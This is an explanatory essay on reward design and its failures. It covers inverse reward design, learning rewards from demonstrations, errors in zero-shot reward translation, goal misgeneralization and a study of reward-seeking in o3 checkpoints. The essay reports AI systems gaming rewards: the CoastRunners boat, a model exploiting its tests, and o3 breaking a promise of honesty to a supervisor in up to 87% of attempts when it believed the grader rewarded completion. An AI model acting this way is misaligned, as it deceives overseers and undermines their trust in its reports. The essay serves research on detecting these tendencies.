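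*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the problem formally. The agent knows the training environment, the written reward r̃, the other rewards the designer could have written, and the behaviour that each would produce. It has to infer the true reward r*. By Bayes' rule,

P(r* | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*) × P(r*)

The main assumption about P(r̃ | r*) is that designers are more likely to write r̃ if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores well under r*.

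Suppose the designer wrote a reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere for the five-state world. The agent can learn something about what the designer wanted from the 0 in D, because it could have gone there, and a designer who badly wanted it in D would probably have written a different reward. It can't learn anything from the 0 in E. Since it could never reach E, its behaviour in training would have been equally good whatever the designer thought of E.

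In a new building, the agent has a third action at A, "cut through", which leads straight to C nine times in ten and to E otherwise. Taken literally, the written reward makes cutting through worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, more than the 0.5 for going right. But if the true reward in E is −10 per step, being there is worth −20, and cutting through is worth 0.5 × (1.8 − 2) = −0.1.

An agent that knows it is uncertain about E may still cut through it. If it thought rewards of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely, the average would be 0, and it would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. An agent that planned for the worst plausible reward would go right. They report that the approach can help reduce side effects and the exploitation of faulty rewards. But such an agent can be too cautious, because it would also refuse the shortcut if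 E were a harmless cupboard.

More evidence from the designer would make it less cautious. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method treats them all as observations of one true reward. A designer who had also written a reward for a building with a way into E would have had to decide what E was worth. The method also makes the designers' work easier, because they no longer have to find one formula that works in every environment.

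Inverse reward design would not have fixed the CoastRunners boat's behavior, because it assumes that the written reward works at least approximately in training, and the game's score failed there. The method is meant for a designer who has already watched the agent, fixed the visible faults, and is about to use it in a new environment.

### Demonstrations in more than one world

If people can't write a good reward, they can show the agent what to do and let it infer the reward. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. But many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always goes right from A may want to be in C, or may want to be in B and not care what follows. They may also love or hate E. More demonstrations in the same world won't settle either question.

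Demonstrations in a different world might reveal more about what a person wants. In the twin world, where "down" leads to E instead of D, the person's choice at A shows whether they prefer C or E. In a building where B is a dead end, a person who still goes right must want B itself. Changing where B leads separates means from ends, which comparisons of short clips failed to do.

Earlier work had shown that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics (the transition function and the starting state) can remove the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are expensive. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

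Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly asks for demonstrations where they should be most informative. To measure this, let H_P be a matrix recording how strongly the best policy under dynamics P responds to small changes in the reward, and let H_k be the sum of these matrices over the k rounds so far. The information gain is

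g_k(P) = ‖H_k^(−1/2) H_P H_k^(−1/2)‖

where the inverse covers only the aspects of the reward that the demonstrations can reveal. The gain is large when behaviour under P depends on some aspect of the reward about which the agent has little evidence. If every demonstration so far came from the original five-state world, for instance, the twin would have a large gain, because there the choice at A depends on E.

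Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the return lost under P by using the estimated reward is at most g_k(P) times a factor that does not depend on P. So the most informative dynamics are also those where using the current estimate could lose the most return. The worst loss over the available dynamics after n rounds is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many dynamics there are. For dynamics outside the set, the loss falls at the same rate, except for a fixed error that more demonstrations cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

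The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal in each world and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A demonstrator who hasn't noticed that B is now a dead end would still go right, out of habit, and the agent would infer the wrong reward. If no feature distinguishes D from E, the agent can't learn that the demonstrator likes one and hates the other, even from the twin.

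### Correcting the reward after training

Separating predictions from the reward doesn't directly help with any of this. A forward-backward agent that had learned CoastRunners well would circle the lagoon as soon as somebody gave it the game's score as a reward, and it would probably do so more competently than an agent still learning.

The designer can try a second reward without retraining. The researchers could watch the boat circle, replace the score with a reward for finishing, and watch again. An ordinary critic would first have to unlearn its high values for the lagoon. This helps when the mistake is visible and reversible, as it is in a simulator, but it helps little when the first attempt takes place in a hospital, where a mistake could do permanent harm.

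The extra step of translating a reward into something the agent can use can also introduce an error that nobody wrote. Zero-shot methods turn the reward into a short vector, and anything the vector can't represent is lost. Suppose the agent has learned two features, "in C" and "in D or E". The designer wants it in D and never in E, and writes a reward of 1 in D and −1 in E. Both states share one feature, so they must share one weight w. Fitting it by least squares, with both states counting equally, means minimising

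(1 − w)² + (−1 − w)² = 2 + 2w²

The best fit is w = 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to go to D, the goal, or to avoid E, which was prohibited.

The result can be worse if the states don't count equally. The fit usually weights states by how often they occur in the agent's data, and dangerous states tend to be rare. If D occurs nine times as often as E, the best fit is w = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the agent receives 0.8 for entering E, the state it was supposed to avoid. No pair of rewards for D and E will make the agent seek one and avoid the other. If the reward in E is lowered to −100, for example, the weight becomes 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and the agent avoids D as well.

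A designer can look for this error before the agent moves by multiplying the features by the fitted weights and comparing the result with the written reward. In the example with equal weights, the two differ by 1 in both D and E. Nobody can compare every state in a large world, but a designer can check a list of forbidden states if somebody has thought to list them and has examples. Another option is to keep the most important prohibitions out of the vector. BFM-Zero, a humanoid controller, does this by applying its penalties for unsafe joint positions throughout training, whatever the task. Those penalties are then as hard to change as any other reward used to train a network.

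### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Even a perfect reward, translated without error, would not settle what the agent has learned to pursue. The answer is fairly clear for an agent that receives a reward as input and plans by searching for the highest total, because the search uses that reward. It is much less clear for a network that had a reward only during training.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that people draw the wrong conclusion from convergence theorems. These theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the best policy for a reward, but only if the agent keeps trying everything. Turner's counterexample is drug addiction. If learners inevitably came to pursue whatever reinforces their behaviour, people would inevitably become addicts, but someone who foresees addiction can decline to try the drug, so it never reinforces their behaviour.

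A reward in D has no effect on an agent that always goes right in a five-state environment. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that computation need not be about reward.

Critics object that the fact that people don't single-mindedly pursue reward is weak evidence about a network trained only by reinforcement learning. Evolution selected human brains for fitness, and much happens in them besides reinforcement learning. Critics also argue that an agent can discover that reward and the task differ without exploring anything exotic. Unless the designers take extraordinary care, the agent will sometimes earn more reward in ordinary training by pursuing reward than by doing the task. Turner doesn't rule out agents that strongly value reward, and claims only that they aren't inevitable.

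Experiments can check whether a trained agent follows the reward or the intended task. The CoinRun agent followed neither, and instead learned a proxy that matched the true goal only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) explores letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This depends on the agent noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, and a level with the coin in a new place looks much like any other.

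### Measuring reward-seeking

One possible proxy is the reward process itself. A language model might learn to work out what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will approve of. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition excludes models that earn high rewards without representing the grader, which is consistent with Turner's distinction.

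When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learns the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each was taught the grader rewards. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because capable models may recognise a test and choose what they think the evaluator wants to see.

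They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The figures are the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
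|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A general increase in suggestibility, with later versions absorbing documents better, is an unlikely explanation. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided increasingly with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

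Both kinds of document made the earlier version break far fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The later version's 87% was close to its original rate, so the striking change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended on who it believed was rewarding honesty.

Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit its tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

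In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but it is a good reason not to assume that every such training run produces reward-seekers.

### Why training might favour it

More varied training helped with CoinRun. Moving the coin penalised agents that only ran to the end of the level, so agents learned to collect the coin. More variety may not help with an agent that guesses what the grader rewards, because no training task penalises a correct guess.

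Training on more varied tasks might even make the problem worse. Suppose a model attempts 10,000 tasks, split evenly among 100 kinds. A trick that works for only one kind can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can be reinforced all 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which enough training diversity lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate even when it starts out very rare.

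Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Discussion of which traits will spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test those arguments quantitatively.

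Training can also spread a trait that the reward function does not reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The chance of a reward depends only on an answer's hidden quality, but one trait is more common among good answers. Training that favours good answers therefore tends to favour the trait too, even though removing it would not reduce the reward. A designer could not find the reason by inspecting the reward function alone.

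Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that would do well in training, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Developers may be able to make the intended motivation score nearly as well. Inoculation prompting, for example, changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with them. Højmark and colleagues note that this technique can still generalise in undesirable ways.

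### A system with no goals of its own

If it is so hard to give a system the right goal, one might prefer a system that has none. The AI safety writer porby calls a system goal agnostic if nobody could correctly describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world outside it. Reinforcement-learning research uses "goal-agnostic" differently, to describe how an agent learns rather than the finished system.

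A system can have no unconditional preferences as a whole and still be dangerous. porby's example is a machine with a switch that selects either a bot that does nothing or a bot that seeks the worst possible outcome. porby therefore also requires that bad behaviour have a negligible probability by default. The leading candidates for meeting both requirements are large language models trained only to predict text. Such a model can continue a text in the voice of a villain, but very few of its possible inputs would lead it to do so.

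An input can still give a goal-agnostic system goals. porby compares this to a thermostat, which is goal agnostic until someone sets it to 72 degrees. A forward-backward agent fits this description fairly well, since it has no particular goal until someone supplies a vector. One commenter proposed a search program whose evaluation function the user fills in. porby agreed that a version of this could qualify as goal agnostic, but warned that a badly chosen evaluation function could still go wrong.

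The hope is that mistakes become survivable, because a system with no stake in the outcome has no motive to hide its workings from researchers or resist correction. Users can also describe what they want in ordinary language, with as much context as they like, and revise the description when the result is wrong.

Critics doubt that people would leave such a system alone. A trading company would want an agent that pursues profit without supervision, and might not care about insider trading if others suffered the harm. porby replies that an optimiser nobody can aim is useless as well as dangerous, so companies would see many small failures first. Another commenter worries about accidents in which a powerful system does something irreversible because it wasn't motivated enough to check. porby largely agrees with the critics about misuse, and attributes to it 75–80% of a roughly 30% chance of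 catastrophe.

The results on o3 raise a further difficulty because porby's argument is strongest for pure predictors, and developers now train their leading models further with reinforcement learning. If this training makes a model favour whatever its grader rewards, that tendency may affect its response to every request, even when the user never mentions a grader.
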